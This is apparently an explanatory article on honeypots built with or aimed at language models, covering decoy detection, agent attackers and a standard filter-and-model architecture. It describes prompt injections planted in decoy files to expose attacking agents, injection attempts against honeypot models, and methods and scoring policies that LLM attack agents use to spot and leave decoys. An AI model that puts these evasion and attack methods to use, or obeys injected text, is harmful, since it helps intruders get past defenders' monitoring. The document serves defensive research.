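# Honeypots for large language models: the research and a standard design

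## What honeypots do and where language models come in

A honeypot, or decoy, is a monitored computer system with no legitimate users. Its owner sets it up to be attacked, in order to detect intruders, keep them busy and record what they do. It may imitate a single login service, a web server or a whole network of machines. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic survey of honeypots and language models, traces the practice back to at least the 1980s. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, entered the field in late 2022. Researchers now use them to write a decoy's replies. They also build decoys to catch attackers that are themselves language models, and imitate language-model services to see who tries to break in.

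In *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (2004), Provos gave three reasons to run a honeypot. It can distract attackers from more valuable machines, give early warning of new kinds of attack, and let the defender examine an intruder closely during and after a break-in. A decoy that only detects contact is enough for early warning. Security teams call this a canary, place it among their real machines and treat the first contact as a sign that somebody is already inside. Distracting or studying an attacker requires a decoy that can hold their attention for longer. Honeypots may also slow down attackers who never encounter one. Bridges and colleagues argue that anyone who suspects decoys has a reason to check the target before using a valuable or secret technique on it, and to try less valuable, well-known attacks first.

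Contact with a honeypot is informative because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. An ordinary server's logs mix an intruder's actions with those of everyone who works on it, and separating the two is slow, expert work. Spitzner argues in *HOSUS (honeypot surveillance system)* that because the decoy has no production value, whatever reaches it is most likely a probe, a scan or an attack, so false alarms are rare. A honeypot also needs no list of known attacks, so it can catch a new one. Spitzner's example is an exploit against dtspcd, a Solaris service, captured in the wild in 2002. Contact doesn't prove an attack, since a misconfigured program or a lost employee can also touch a decoy. A single contact also tells the owner very little about who made it.

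### Interaction levels, and the price of realism

Honeypots differ in how much real functionality they offer, which researchers call the interaction level. Honeyd, a program Provos presented in 2004, is at the low end. It simulates computers at the network level. Each simulated computer has an unallocated network address and answers traffic as a chosen operating system would, so a scanning tool reports it as a real machine. An attacker who tries to go further gets a small set of scripted responses.

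Cowrie, an open-source honeypot maintained by Michel Oosterhof, is the standard example of medium interaction. It imitates a Unix computer that accepts logins over SSH or Telnet, protocols for typing commands on a remote machine. Attackers who guess a password get what looks like a shell (the program that reads typed commands and prints the results) and a fake file system where they can add and remove files. Python code produces the responses to their commands, and Cowrie logs the whole session.

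A high-interaction honeypot is a real server that its owner exposes on purpose and watches. Cowrie can also support this setup with its proxy mode, which passes the attacker's session to another system and records what happens there.

Honeypots that allow more interaction are more realistic, but they are also riskier and take more work to run. A low-interaction decoy is safe and needs little upkeep, but a careful attacker soon recognises it. Medium-interaction systems are convincing for longer but fail on commands that their programmers did not foresee, a weakness that Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues (2026), in *HydraPoT*, attribute to the fixed logic behind the replies. A real server answers every command correctly, but an intruder who takes it over can use it to attack third parties. The owner can reduce that risk by blocking egress, the traffic that leaves the honeypot. This also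 makes the server less convincing, because being unable to connect outwards gives the attacker a clue that it is a honeypot.

A language model trained on a large amount of text about computers can produce a plausible reply to almost any command, with no real machine behind it for an intruder to take over. Bridges and colleagues describe the hope for a decoy as convincing as a real server but as quick to set up and safe to run as a simple scripted one. By October 2025, they saw only incremental progress in real deployments.

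Cowrie's *Using the LLM Backend* describes an experimental mode in which a model writes the shell output, and advertises a high-interaction experience without a real system. The same page says that every command requires a paid call to the model and takes one to three seconds. The program keeps only the last ten commands as context, the model may contradict the state of its own imaginary file system, and downloads are simulated. If interaction level means real functionality, this mode offers hardly any, but it lets an attacker type a wider range of things and still get a believable answer.

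### Models, agents and what surrounds them

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of requests and good responses. For decoys, it matters that the output can vary from one run to the next and that the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Some models run only on their developer's servers, behind a paid interface. Others have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware.

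An LLM agent is a language model that plans and calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. In the honeypot literature, the goal is usually an attack. The model needs a program around it, called the harness, to supply its tools, memory and standing instructions. Two attackers running the same model in different harnesses can behave quite differently.

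Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can type a sentence to try to make the model behind a honeypot drop its role, and a defender can hide a sentence in a decoy file for an attacking agent to read and follow.

A honeytoken is a piece of fake data, such as a password or a customer record, that reveals an intruder when somebody uses it. Fingerprinting means using observable signs to recognise that a system is a honeypot, or to identify the model and harness driving an attacker. Researchers mostly describe what attackers did using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue dating from 2015. It sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's aim, such as reconnaissance) and techniques (the means, such as scanning for open ports).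 Procedures, at a lower level, are the exact commands. Bridges and colleagues counted 14 tactics in 2025.

### Engine, quarry and bait

An LLM-powered honeypot is a decoy that uses a language model to write some or all of its replies. McKee and Noever (2023) were probably the first to propose one, in *Chatbots in a Honeypot World*. In December 2022 they gave ChatGPT ten tasks, each starting with a prompt of the same form, such as an instruction to act as a Linux terminal, reply only with what the terminal would show, and write no explanations. Other versions of the prompt had ChatGPT act as a Windows or Macintosh command line or a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running Python code. Some tasks simulated an intruder's actions, such as deleting a key from the Windows registry, changing a file's time stamp to mislead investigators, and mapping a network with the scanner nmap. ChatGPT could then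 keep track of about 8,000 tokens of conversation, which McKee and Noever thought might allow hours of interaction before the instructions had to be repeated. The tasks were demonstrations, and McKee and Noever did not test the system on attackers or score its answers against those of a real machine.

Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2023), in *LLM in the Shell*, turned the idea into working software. Their honeypot, shelLM, sits behind an SSH server and passes each command to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program builds a new prompt each time from a fixed text on how a Linux shell should behave, the full history of commands and replies, and the new command. It then adds the model's reply to the history. It also saves the history to a file under the attacker's network address and username, so a document that an intruder creates one day is still there the next.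 When the history outgrows the context window of 16,000 tokens, the program deletes it and the decoy starts over. Because the program resends everything with each command, input accounted for $4.99 of the experiment's $5.29 cost.

In that experiment, twelve security specialists typed 226 commands and judged whether each reply gave the decoy away. Three Linux experts then checked the judgements. The headline result, a "true negative rate" of 0.90, means that the participants accepted 167 of the 184 replies that the experts considered realistic. The experts found the remaining 42 replies faulty, and the participants caught 41 of those. These figures suggest that GPT-3.5 got nearly one reply in five wrong and that specialists who knew they were using a honeypot almost always noticed. The study could not show whether users would identify the honeypot on their own, because Sladić and colleagues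 had told every participant in advance that it was one. Saengtong and colleagues nevertheless later summarised it as showing that most users could not reliably do so.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and researchers have moved on from judging single replies to a harder test. *ReconPotBench* (2026) tests whether a honeypot stays believable as the attacker keeps going. Each case chains three rounds of reconnaissance, covering network, software and hardware. A reply that looks fine alone can still fail once later rounds depend on it.

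Some honeypots are designed to detect attackers that are language models. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) modified Cowrie, without using a language model to generate its replies. They planted prompt injections in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. One injection, addressed to "LLM", contained a request to enter a meaningless command, cat8193, before continuing with the task. A scripted bot ignores such a request. A human could comply but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the agents that the researchers tested beforehand typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential agents, or roughly one in a million, at a time when attacks by agents were only starting to appear.

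A language model, or something that looks like one, can be the bait that attracts the attacker. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy called Ollure that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices listed nearly 20,000 exposed installations. Ollure runs no model. It returns correctly formatted replies, looks up common prompts in a dictionary, works out simple sums and waits a realistic time before answering. In 84 days, from June to September 2026, four copies logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Most were automated attempts to discover the service and list its models, but Elzer and colleagues also recorded prompt injections, attempts to install cryptocurrency miners and other real attacks. They describe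 research on models as bait as only just emerging, while the use of models to improve decoys and the deception of attacking models each have an established literature.

Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* uses the term for a separate practice, luring web scrapers into mazes of worthless pages to waste their computing budgets.

### Three tiers of attacker

By October 2025, Bridges and colleagues had tabulated sixteen studies of LLM-powered honeypots. Many of the early groups did not cite one another, but their designs were converging on similar parts, including a filter in front of the model and a component that tracks what the attacker has changed. Bridges and colleagues found less agreement on whom these systems were supposed to fool, and proposed three tiers of target.

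Tier 1 consists of scripted bots, which run a fixed sequence of steps at high volume. Model-written replies are mostly wasted on them, and a static decoy is enough. Tier 2 consists of LLM agents, which read the replies and adapt. Tier 3 consists of skilled humans. Bridges and colleagues consider any simulation insufficient for them, because they will eventually open an interactive text editor or try to download and run a program, which text alone cannot simulate. Defenders who want to study Tier 3 probably need a real system.

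The survey concludes that LLM-powered honeypots should aim at Tier 2. Part of the appeal is the cost to attackers. An agent uses paid model time with every step it takes in a decoy, so a decoy that keeps it exploring runs up the attacker's model bill, which is called a denial of wallet. An attacker can do the same to the owner of an LLM-powered honeypot by flooding it with commands.

The case for Tier 2 is largely by elimination, since bots are too simple to need the deception and people are too clever to fall for it. Bridges and colleagues present their view of what it takes to deceive an agent as a conjecture. The tiers are also less distinct than their numbering suggests. One visitor to Reworr and Volkov's honeypot obeyed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it could have been a slow agent, or a person who was curious or had a model's help.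 Agents are also not obviously easier to fool than people. The survey cites Beekeeper, which uses a language model to check honeypots for unrealistic behaviour, and an attacker's agent could run the same checks on every machine it enters.

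## How attackers recognise a decoy

Attackers have had automated tools for spotting honeypots since at least 2004. Bridges and colleagues sort the signs that reveal a decoy into four groups, which they call detection vectors: the machine's contents and network posture, its outputs and their timing, the functions it lacks, and combinations of signs that a classifier weighs together. These groups have held for two decades, even as particular tricks have changed. Because a language model only produces text, it can correct some of these faults but not others, and the groups help to separate the two.

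### Contents and network posture

A machine's posture is what it shows to the network: its open ports, the services behind them, and the banners (greeting lines with a program's name and version) that those services send. A machine looks suspicious if these details don't fit what it is supposed to be, as when a small household device seems to run several databases or a server has far too little memory for its stated job. Once inside, an attacker can look for the user accounts and folders that come with a well-known honeypot, or notice that the machine has none of the files and applications that ordinary use leaves behind.

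Language models can fix much of this by writing different, plausible contents for every decoy. They can do so before any attacker arrives, so the attacker never has to wait for the model. The owner can also fix a good deal by hand. According to Bridges and colleagues, Cabral and colleagues showed that changing Cowrie's banners, file system and network services makes it significantly harder to detect.

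A model cannot hide an open port or change how the machine handles network traffic, because other software controls both before any text reaches the model. Low- and medium-interaction honeypots use off-the-shelf libraries for protocols such as SSH, and these libraries differ subtly from the programs that real servers run. *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) called this a fatal flaw and showed that a single packet was enough to expose the difference. Its detection method had an error rate below 2% when set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, and it found 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds on the internet. An LLM-powered honeypot built on the same libraries has the same flaw, however good its replies are.

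Many owners left their honeypots in roughly the default configuration, which made them easy to recognise. In *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait. An Internet-Wide View of Self-Revealing Honeypots*, Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues (2019) searched for 14 open-source honeypot programs using 20 signatures, each a characteristic banner, web response or error message returned by a single request. To check for false alarms, they first tested the signatures on servers that were almost certainly genuine, including 8,744 addresses belonging to the 10,000 top-ranked websites, and got no matches. They then applied the signatures to internet scans, mostly from April 2018, and found 19,208 honeypots in 637 separately run networks. According to Bridges and colleagues, Srinivasa and colleagues later added identifiers from other studies and found more than 21,000.

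Some of these were probably abandoned student projects. But one cluster belonged to a well-known security centre, which was using it to monitor live attacks, and Morishita and colleagues found attackers storing malware on some of the others. Honeypots were also poorly maintained. *Counting Outdated Honeypots* (Vetterl, Clayton and Walden, 2019) describes a year of repeated scans that found thousands of copies of Cowrie and Kippo, another SSH honeypot, and showed which of them lacked updates. These counts are too old to show how many decoys are easy to spot today, but they matter when reading older attack statistics, because attackers who check for default honeypots will be missing from the data those honeypots collect.

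### Outputs and timing

Attackers can recognise a decoy by a wrong reply, or by a correct reply that arrives at the wrong time. The Unix program top, for example, keeps refreshing its list of running processes, while a simple decoy prints the list once. Timing exposed decoys long before they used language models. Researchers could identify Honeyd because the delays on its simulated network links differed from real ones by as much as a factor of ten, and others later trained classifiers on such delays.

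A honeypot that uses a language model gives replies that fit the context and vary between sessions, so an attacker can no longer recognise it by searching for a fixed string. However, it also has longer delays. *LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) compared 13 models as the engine of an SSH honeypot. The most reliable, Google's Gemini 2.0 and two small open-weight models, took around three seconds per reply on average, whereas a real shell lists a folder almost instantly. Even smaller models often gave wrong answers or stopped imitating a shell.

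Replies can also come too quickly. Bridges and colleagues cite a seven-protocol honeypot whose delays were sometimes unrealistically long and sometimes unusually short. An owner can delay a fast reply, but can speed up a slow one only by storing answers in advance. Storing them only for common commands could reveal the decoy in a new way, because an attacker might notice that the machine answers some simple commands at once and takes three seconds over others that should be just as quick.

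### Missing functions

In 2004, Krawetz described a tool called Honeypot Hunter, which email spammers used to check the proxy servers that hid their addresses. The tool sent a suspected proxy a request to connect back to a machine the spammer controlled. If the proxy reported success but no connection arrived, it was a decoy.

The same check works on an LLM-powered honeypot. The model can write a convincing progress bar for a download or report a connection to a remote server, but no traffic leaves the machine. According to Bridges and colleagues, simulation cannot provide real traffic, real file changes or program execution, among other things. Better models will not change this, because the attacker is checking for an effect outside the text.

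Some botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control) test a newly captured machine by checking whether it can launch further attacks. A decoy that blocks outgoing traffic to protect third parties will fail this test.

### Several signs at once

A slow reply may only mean that a server is busy, but it is much stronger evidence of a decoy when the machine also has a default user account and a failed download. Huang and colleagues trained standard machine-learning classifiers on a combination of the services a machine offers, features of its network traffic and its response times. Bridges and colleagues report that accuracy was high. However, the training labels came partly from websites that already identified honeypots, so the classifiers may have learned to find decoys that other methods could already find.

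Repairing one fault therefore helps the defender less than it seems to. Varied, model-written replies defeat fixed signatures and make the decoy harder to classify, but the attacker can still recognise it by its delays, open ports and missing traffic.

### Attackers that are language models

A language model can assess such signs without special training. Bridges and colleagues report that *Beekeeper* (Ilg, Germek and colleagues, 2025), the honeypot checker, found that trying to download a file and then use it often exposed a decoy. The model identified the same weakness that the spammers' tool had exploited two decades earlier.

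*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured how much an attacking agent gains from knowing the signs of a honeypot in advance. Its system, also called Rouxii, is an automated penetration tester, a tool for attacking a network with its owner's permission. A language model chooses the probes, fixed programs run them, and the model judges whether each service is real, a honeypot or absent. The runs differed only in what the model received. In half of them, it received just the raw results. In the other half, it also received a list of the known honeypot fingerprints present in those results and a rule for classifying them.

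The experiment ran three open-weight models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on eleven network layouts, twelve times each. The decoys were Cowrie, Conpot (which imitates industrial controllers) and GasPot (which imitates the tank gauges at petrol stations). The experiment produced 1,544 reports, including those from two existing attack tools run for comparison. The models correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypot services (19%) without the extra information and 979 (97%) with it. The probes found suspicious signs about equally often in both halves of the experiment, so the models without the extra information usually had the evidence but did not interpret it correctly.

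Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than evidence, limits detection, but their prompt went beyond framing by pointing out published fingerprints of these same decoys and explaining how to classify them. The 97% shows how reliably a model can apply known signatures, and it is weak evidence about decoys that nobody has fingerprinted. Most of the gain also came from the industrial systems, where the experiment had no real devices for comparison. A model that called every industrial service a honeypot would have got a perfect score on them, so these runs don't show how often a model would mistake a real industrial service for a decoy.

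SSH gives a fairer test because some layouts contained a genuine SSH server. Across the three models, uninformed agents recognised Cowrie in 98 of 144 cases and informed agents in 141. Uninformed agents mistook the genuine server for a decoy in seven of 142 judgements, and informed agents did so once. The information clearly helped, but uninformed agents already recognised this popular honeypot about two-thirds of the time.

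The models recognised the decoy from oddities such as a login that accepted nonsensical user names. They were also sometimes suspicious for bad reasons. One model, running in a comparison tool, objected to a web page dated 16 July 2026 because it took the date to be in the future. The tests took place in the summer of 2026, so the date may have been correct.

A warning alone had a smaller effect. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its next move, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. When uninformed agents had first chosen to attack, the warning made them avoid the target in 23% of cases, compared with 40% for informed agents. People seem to respond differently to warnings. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional attackers in which those who knew that deception was possible made less progress, even when they could not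 reliably identify the decoys. Telling human intruders that decoys exist might therefore help an owner, but an agent with a good list of fingerprints could use the same knowledge to its advantage.

PentestGPT, one of the comparison tools, was poorly prepared and mostly relied on general-purpose tools that do not support industrial protocols. It reached a verdict on only 382 of the 1,008 honeypot services and got stuck on the rest. In 115 of those cases it reported findings about ports it had never contacted. Its slowest round took about 149 minutes, against roughly five for the uninformed version of Rouxii. It might have got stuck on real equipment too, so its failures may not be a success for the decoys.

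The agent did not always leave after recognising a decoy. The researchers had also supplied ready-made attacks on flaws in the honeypot software, and when the program let informed agents choose whether to attack, they did so in 655 of 663 cases. Cowrie's maintainers have since fixed the flaw that the researchers reported to them. None of the three decoys used a language model, so it is still unclear how well an informed agent would do against model-written replies. *Honeyval* (2026) offers a framework for testing language-model decoys on the web protocol HTTP.

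### Stay or leave

An agent can decide whether the next step is worth its cost without being certain that a machine is a decoy. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with a fixed budget for model calls and a list of machines that all look vulnerable, some of which are honeypots. The attacker tries to break into as many real machines as possible before the money runs out.

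Their policy has two checks. Before the agent attacks a machine, a separate program tests how it handles network protocols and rejects it only if the signs of a honeypot are strong. The agent then ranks the remaining machines by a score:

score = b × V − (1 − b) × P − μ × c

Here b is how genuine the machine looks, from 0 to 1, V is the severity of its known vulnerability, P is a penalty for entering a honeypot, and c is the money already spent on that machine. The multiplier μ rises when the agent spends faster than planned and falls when it spends more slowly. Xie and colleagues set P at 0.438. If two untouched machines both have a severity of 0.9, but b is 0.7 for one and 0.5 for the other, they score about 0.50 and 0.23, so the agent tries the more genuine-looking one first. As the agent spends more on that machine, its score drops and eventually falls below the other's.

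After a successful break-in, another program checks whether the shell behaves consistently and whether the machine can send data to an external collection point. If either check fails, the agent leaves.

Xie and colleagues tested the policy on 20 machines, eight of them honeypots, with an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025. The first check caught half of the honeypots and rejected no real machines. The check after entry distinguished all eight honeypots from the eight real machines it was tried on, and cut the average cost of entering a honeypot from $0.50 to about $0.04. The separation was perfect largely because the researchers had blocked outgoing connections on the honeypots and allowed them on the real machines. Many organisations also restrict outgoing traffic on ordinary servers, where a blocked connection would be much weaker evidence of a honeypot.

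With $5 to spend, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 real machines using the full policy, 3.00 when it split the money evenly and 2.33 when it chose at random. With $1, all three policies did equally badly. There were only three runs per budget, so the $5 averages come from totals of eleven, nine and seven machines. The agent was capable of breaking into only four of the twelve real machines.

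The researchers also removed parts of the policy one at a time. The average fell to 3.33 without the first check, to 2.66 without the check after entry, and to 0.33 without the rising charge for money already spent. In this test, giving up on an expensive target mattered far more than recognising honeypots. This limits how far a defender can run up an attacker's model bill, because an agent with a strict spending rule will leave even a convincing decoy once it has cost enough. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest judging a honeypot partly by how much the attacker spends before reaching a confident decision.

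For the design of a decoy, these findings lead to the following requirements:

- Give every decoy its own banners, accounts and files, and make its ports and hardware fit the machine it imitates.
- Let the genuine server software handle the network protocol, and use the model only for what comes after it.
- Match the response times of a real machine, including the differences between quick and slow commands.
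- Decide in advance which downloads, programs and outgoing connections will really work, and apply the same outgoing restrictions to nearby real servers where possible.
- Keep the honeypot software updated and isolated, since an agent that recognises it may attack it.
- Test the decoy against agents that know the published fingerprints, alongside real machines of the same kind, and record what each agent spends before it decides.

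## The standard design and its request filter

Early LLM-powered honeypots such as shelLM passed every command straight to a model. Later groups added components around the model to cut costs, keep replies consistent and protect the model from attackers. Bridges and colleagues combined these designs into what they call the canonical architecture. Besides the model, it typically has a request filter and a state manager, which tracks the attacker's changes. They consider two more components optional in a simple system, one to assemble the prompt and one to shorten the session's history. Any honeypot also needs a server that attackers can reach and somewhere to keep its logs.

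### One command, step by step

Guan, Cao and Zhu (2024), in *HoneyLLM*, describe a real attack in which the intruder wrote some text to a hidden file, /dev/.dabag, and a few commands later typed "cat /dev/.dabag" to read it back. In the full design, the second command would take this route:

1. The attacker-facing server, which maintains the SSH connection, reads the line and hands it on.
2. The filter/router looks for reasons not to use the model. It compares the session with known scans, checks how many requests the visitor has already made, and looks for text aimed at the model.
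3. The deterministic responder, which is ordinary code with a store of prepared replies, answers if the command is simple. It could handle "whoami", which prints the user's name. It has no stored answer for a file that the attacker has just written, so the router sends the command towards the model.
4. The system state manager supplies the current facts about the imaginary machine, such as the folder the attacker is in and the existence of the new file.
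5. The session history curator selects the earlier exchanges that still matter, here the command that wrote the file, and drops the rest to save tokens.
6. The prompt creator joins all this to the standing instructions and the new command.
7. The model writes what a shell would show, and the server returns it to the attacker.
8. The data store keeps the command and the reply for later analysis.

Without the middle steps, the decoy can fail. GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt did not keep a consistent record of the file, and when the attacker asked for it, replied that it did not exist.

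Commands that change something must also update the record. Guan and colleagues do this by also asking the model whether the command might affect later replies, so one command can take two model calls. When the model in AI Sweden's *CyberGuard* (2024), a project based on Cowrie, lists a folder, the program creates the listed files and folders inside the honeypot. In principle, ordinary code can then answer later questions about them, and the model needs less stored history.

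The diagram shows one model, but a honeypot may use several. Bridges and colleagues suggest a single base model with a small, separately trained add-on for each protocol. The owner then needs to keep only one large model in memory to imitate SSH, a database and a mail server.

### What the diagram leaves out

The published figure does not show the data store, and its caption mentions only that the honeypot logs all interactions there. A record of commands and replies may be enough for an ordinary honeypot. If the honeypot uses a model, the owner also needs to know which component wrote each reply, because a strange answer could come from the cache, the model or text the attacker injected. In *Galah* (2024), Karimi publishes a sample log for an open-source web honeypot. The log includes the model's name and its temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies. To reproduce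 a session, the owner would also need the full prompt.

The figure also has no component for controlling egress, which even a honeypot that only produces text may need. Splunk's *Introducing DECEIVE*, about an SSH honeypot of this kind, points out that no real system executes the attacker's commands and that attackers cannot open network connections through it, but still urges caution because the honeypot's own code may have flaws. An intruder who exploited one would be on a real machine, which in most designs can connect to the model provider and holds the key to the owner's paid account. Cowrie's documentation warns owners to secure the file containing this key. A firewall that lets the machine contact only the model provider and the log server would limit the damage, although the intruder could still make calls at the owner's expense.

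Some designs execute part of the attacker's input. *SBASH* (2025), a framework for shell honeypots, runs commands such as cd, mv and rm natively and uses the model for commands that need a written answer. This saves model calls and keeps the file system correct, but the native part needs the same isolation as any other honeypot that runs real commands.

Finally, the diagram does not cover what happens when the model fails. The model's provider may be unavailable, or the honeypot may reach its spending limit mid-session. If the honeypot then stops answering or prints the provider's error message, the attacker learns that it is a honeypot. Falling back to scripted replies is less revealing.

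### Recognising scans

Most visitors to a public honeypot are scripted bots. Guan and colleagues found that scans by such bots usually have distinct fingerprints, so simple matching can identify them. Their honeypot, HoneyLLM, sends matching sessions to Cowrie and the others to a commercial model.

Fan, Yang and colleagues published another honeypot called HoneyLLM in 2024. According to Bridges and colleagues, it uses a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to filter out problematic inputs before they reach the model.

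In May 2024, Guan and colleagues ran three copies of their system on the internet for three weeks, each with a different model, alongside a honeypot that ran only Cowrie. Excluding scans, sessions averaged 2.96 commands on Cowrie, 4.37 with GPT-3.5, 5.36 with Claude 3 Haiku and 5.83 with GPT-4o.

Some of that difference may come from how HoneyLLM counted sessions. To stay within the provider's limits, it let the model handle one session at a time and sent all other visitors to Cowrie. Its average included only the sessions the model handled. If a bot opened twenty short connections at once, at most one would count towards that average, while all twenty could count towards the average of the Cowrie-only honeypot. The other HoneyLLM, by Fan and colleagues, found that long sessions were more frequent with GPT-4o than with Cowrie or Amun, another traditional honeypot. That result is harder to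 interpret because they measured length in clock time. A decoy that takes seconds to reply will have longer sessions even if the attacker types nothing more.

It is also unclear how much traffic such a filter removes. Bridges and colleagues, citing Guan and colleagues, say that simple scanning scripts made up 99.2% of all honeypot activity. But Guan and colleagues report that 2,672 sessions on the GPT-3.5 honeypot, about 9.8% of the total, were unique and effective. That leaves 90.2%, so the 99.2% figure may be an error. Even 90.2% probably overstates the share of scans, since it seems to include sessions that went to Cowrie only because the model was busy. The share also varies widely between honeypots. In two large datasets that Bridges and colleagues take from Wang and colleagues, only 0.58% and 0.048% of connections led to a valid attack session after login.

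Matching is also harder when a script changes its inputs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* describes an attempt to group Cowrie sessions by hashing their commands, which means computing a short code that is identical only for identical text. For sessions of 22 commands, the analyst expected tens or hundreds of thousands of matches and found four. The scripts did the same thing each time but used a different password, which changed the hash. A useful signature therefore has to leave out the parts that vary, but one that leaves out too much will also match people and agents.

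### Stored replies

A cache stores replies so that the honeypot can reuse them without calling the model again. Bridges and colleagues credit the idea, for shell honeypots, to Ragsdale and Boppana (2023), in *On Designing Low-Risk Honeypots Using Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Models With Curated Inputs*. The paper proposed caching replies that should be the same every time and removing earlier commands from the prompt if they had not changed anything. Bridges and colleagues report that the GPT-3.5 honeypot's replies were slightly closer to a real system's than Cowrie's were, and that it got further through recorded attack campaigns, in which Cowrie often failed within the first few commands. Both tests concern the quality of the replies, so they give little evidence of how much the cache saved.

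*HoneyGPT* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, also routes simple commands to a cache or a traditional emulator. Karimi's Galah, a honeypot that uses a model to answer any web request, caches each reply for 24 hours by default and reuses it when an identical request arrives on the same port. The owner can change the period, turn the cache off or keep replies forever.

Deciding which replies are safe to store is difficult. The operating system's name can stay the same for months, but the time changes constantly, and a folder listing is correct only until somebody adds a file. A cache that matches requests but ignores the machine's state will eventually return a reply that contradicts a change the attacker has made. For example, an attacker who loads a page, changes it and loads it again within the day would get the old version. One remedy is to store replies only for commands that neither depend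 on the state nor change it. Another is to discard a stored reply whenever the state manager records a relevant change.

Caching does little against somebody who is trying to run up the bill. They can add a few random characters to each web address, so that every request misses the cache and needs a model call.

### Rate limits and the bill

To illustrate a denial of wallet, assume that a honeypot receives 10,000 requests a day, that each request sent to the model uses 3,000 tokens for the prompt and reply combined, and that the provider charges $1 per million tokens.

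| Share of requests filtered out | Requests reaching the model | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 30,000,000 | $30.00 |
| 90.2% | 980 | 2,940,000 | $2.94 |
| 99.2% | 80 | 240,000 | $0.24 |

The bills calculated from the two published figures for the same experiment therefore differ by a factor of twelve. Even the higher bill may be too low, because the 90.2% is a share of sessions, not of requests. If the sessions that pass the filter contain more commands on average than the scans do, they make up more than 9.8% of the requests.

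These sums also assume that every request costs the same. If the honeypot resends the whole history with every command, each request in a session costs more than the last. With a fixed prompt of 1,500 tokens and another 300 for every earlier command and its reply, ten sessions of ten commands use 285,000 input tokens in total, while one session of a hundred commands uses 1,635,000, almost six times as many. Keeping only the last ten commands, as Cowrie's language-model mode does, would reduce that to about 434,000. A limit on the number of requests therefore doesn't control the bill unless the owner also limits the length of the prompt.

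Providers also limit use, usually in tokens per minute. According to Guan and colleagues, entry-level customers in 2024 could use 60,000 tokens a minute with GPT-3.5, 30,000 with GPT-4o and 10,000 with Claude 3 Opus. The 10,000 requests in the example average almost 21,000 tokens a minute, about twice the Opus limit. They would fit within the GPT-4o limit if they arrived evenly, but real traffic arrives in bursts. In a two-hour period in May 2024 that Guan and colleagues examined, token use stayed well within the limits with the filter, but they estimate that it would have exceeded them without it. Everyday scanning alone can therefore stop an LLM-powered honeypot from working if it has no filter.

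A limit per visitor prevents one address from using up the whole allowance. RamNode's *Threat Intelligence Platform Series*, a guide from a hosting company, recommends one, along with a nightly alert if the previous day's spending was too high. But an attacker with a botnet can stay under the limit at every address, and the alert arrives only after the money is spent. The filter lowers the cost of ordinary traffic, but an attacker who knows what it lets through can still cause the full $30 of model use. Only a hard cap on total spending sets a maximum loss, so Karimi tells users to set a usage limit with the provider.

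A hard cap turns the attack into a denial of service, because the model stops answering anyone once the cap is reached. Allowing only one session at a time makes denial of service much easier, since an attacker can occupy the model by keeping a single session open while all other visitors get Cowrie. Running an open-weight model on the owner's own hardware avoids per-token charges, but a flood of requests can still overload the machine.

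### What a wrong verdict costs

A filter can let a scan through to the model, which costs a third of a cent per request at the prices in the example. It can also mistake an interesting attacker for a scan and respond with Cowrie or a fixed reply. The attacker then types perhaps three fewer commands, if the averages reported by Guan and colleagues are a guide, and may recognise Cowrie from its published fingerprints, so the owner can lose the session that the honeypot was set up to record. Nobody is likely to notice this mistake, because the session is logged among the scans.

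A language-model agent is at particular risk of this. It may well begin with the same steps as a script, checking the operating system and hardware, so a filter that decides after two or three commands has little evidence to distinguish the two.

Even so, the owner can't send every request to the model. Reworr and Volkov's honeypot recorded about one potential agent per million hacking attempts. If each attempt were one request of 3,000 tokens, the owner of an unfiltered honeypot would spend about $3,000 for each agent recorded. A filter that removed 90.2% of the traffic would reduce this to about $300, and one that removed 99.2% to about $24, provided that it never removed an agent. If the filter wrongly rejected half the agents, both amounts would double. Removing many more scans is therefore worth losing some agents if money is the only concern, but not if the owner wants to study agents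 and may see only one in several weeks. Reworr and Volkov's rate is an early one, so an agent today probably costs less to find.

A filtering mistake matters less if the honeypot can correct it. Guan and colleagues propose handling simple commands with a low-interaction honeypot and complex ones with the model, and copying the low-interaction honeypot's log into the model's prompt. A visitor who looked like a scanner could then move to the model after typing something unusual, and the prompt would include what the visitor had already seen. They had not built this when they published. AI Sweden's project also had yet to work out which commands to send to the model.

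A language model can also make the routing decision. The prompts published with *Honeyval*, the test framework for web decoys, include one for a routing classifier and another for a router that selects a template. A model can interpret a request that no signature covers, but using it to read every request brings back much of the cost and delay that the filter was meant to remove. It makes more sense to use the model after a cheap filter has removed the obvious scans.

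### Screening for injected instructions

*SBASH* guards against prompt injection by checking each input against a list of the default shell commands, so that a question such as "Are you an LLM?" does not reach the model. The honeypot can answer such a question as a real shell would, by treating the first word as the name of a program and reporting that it could not find it.

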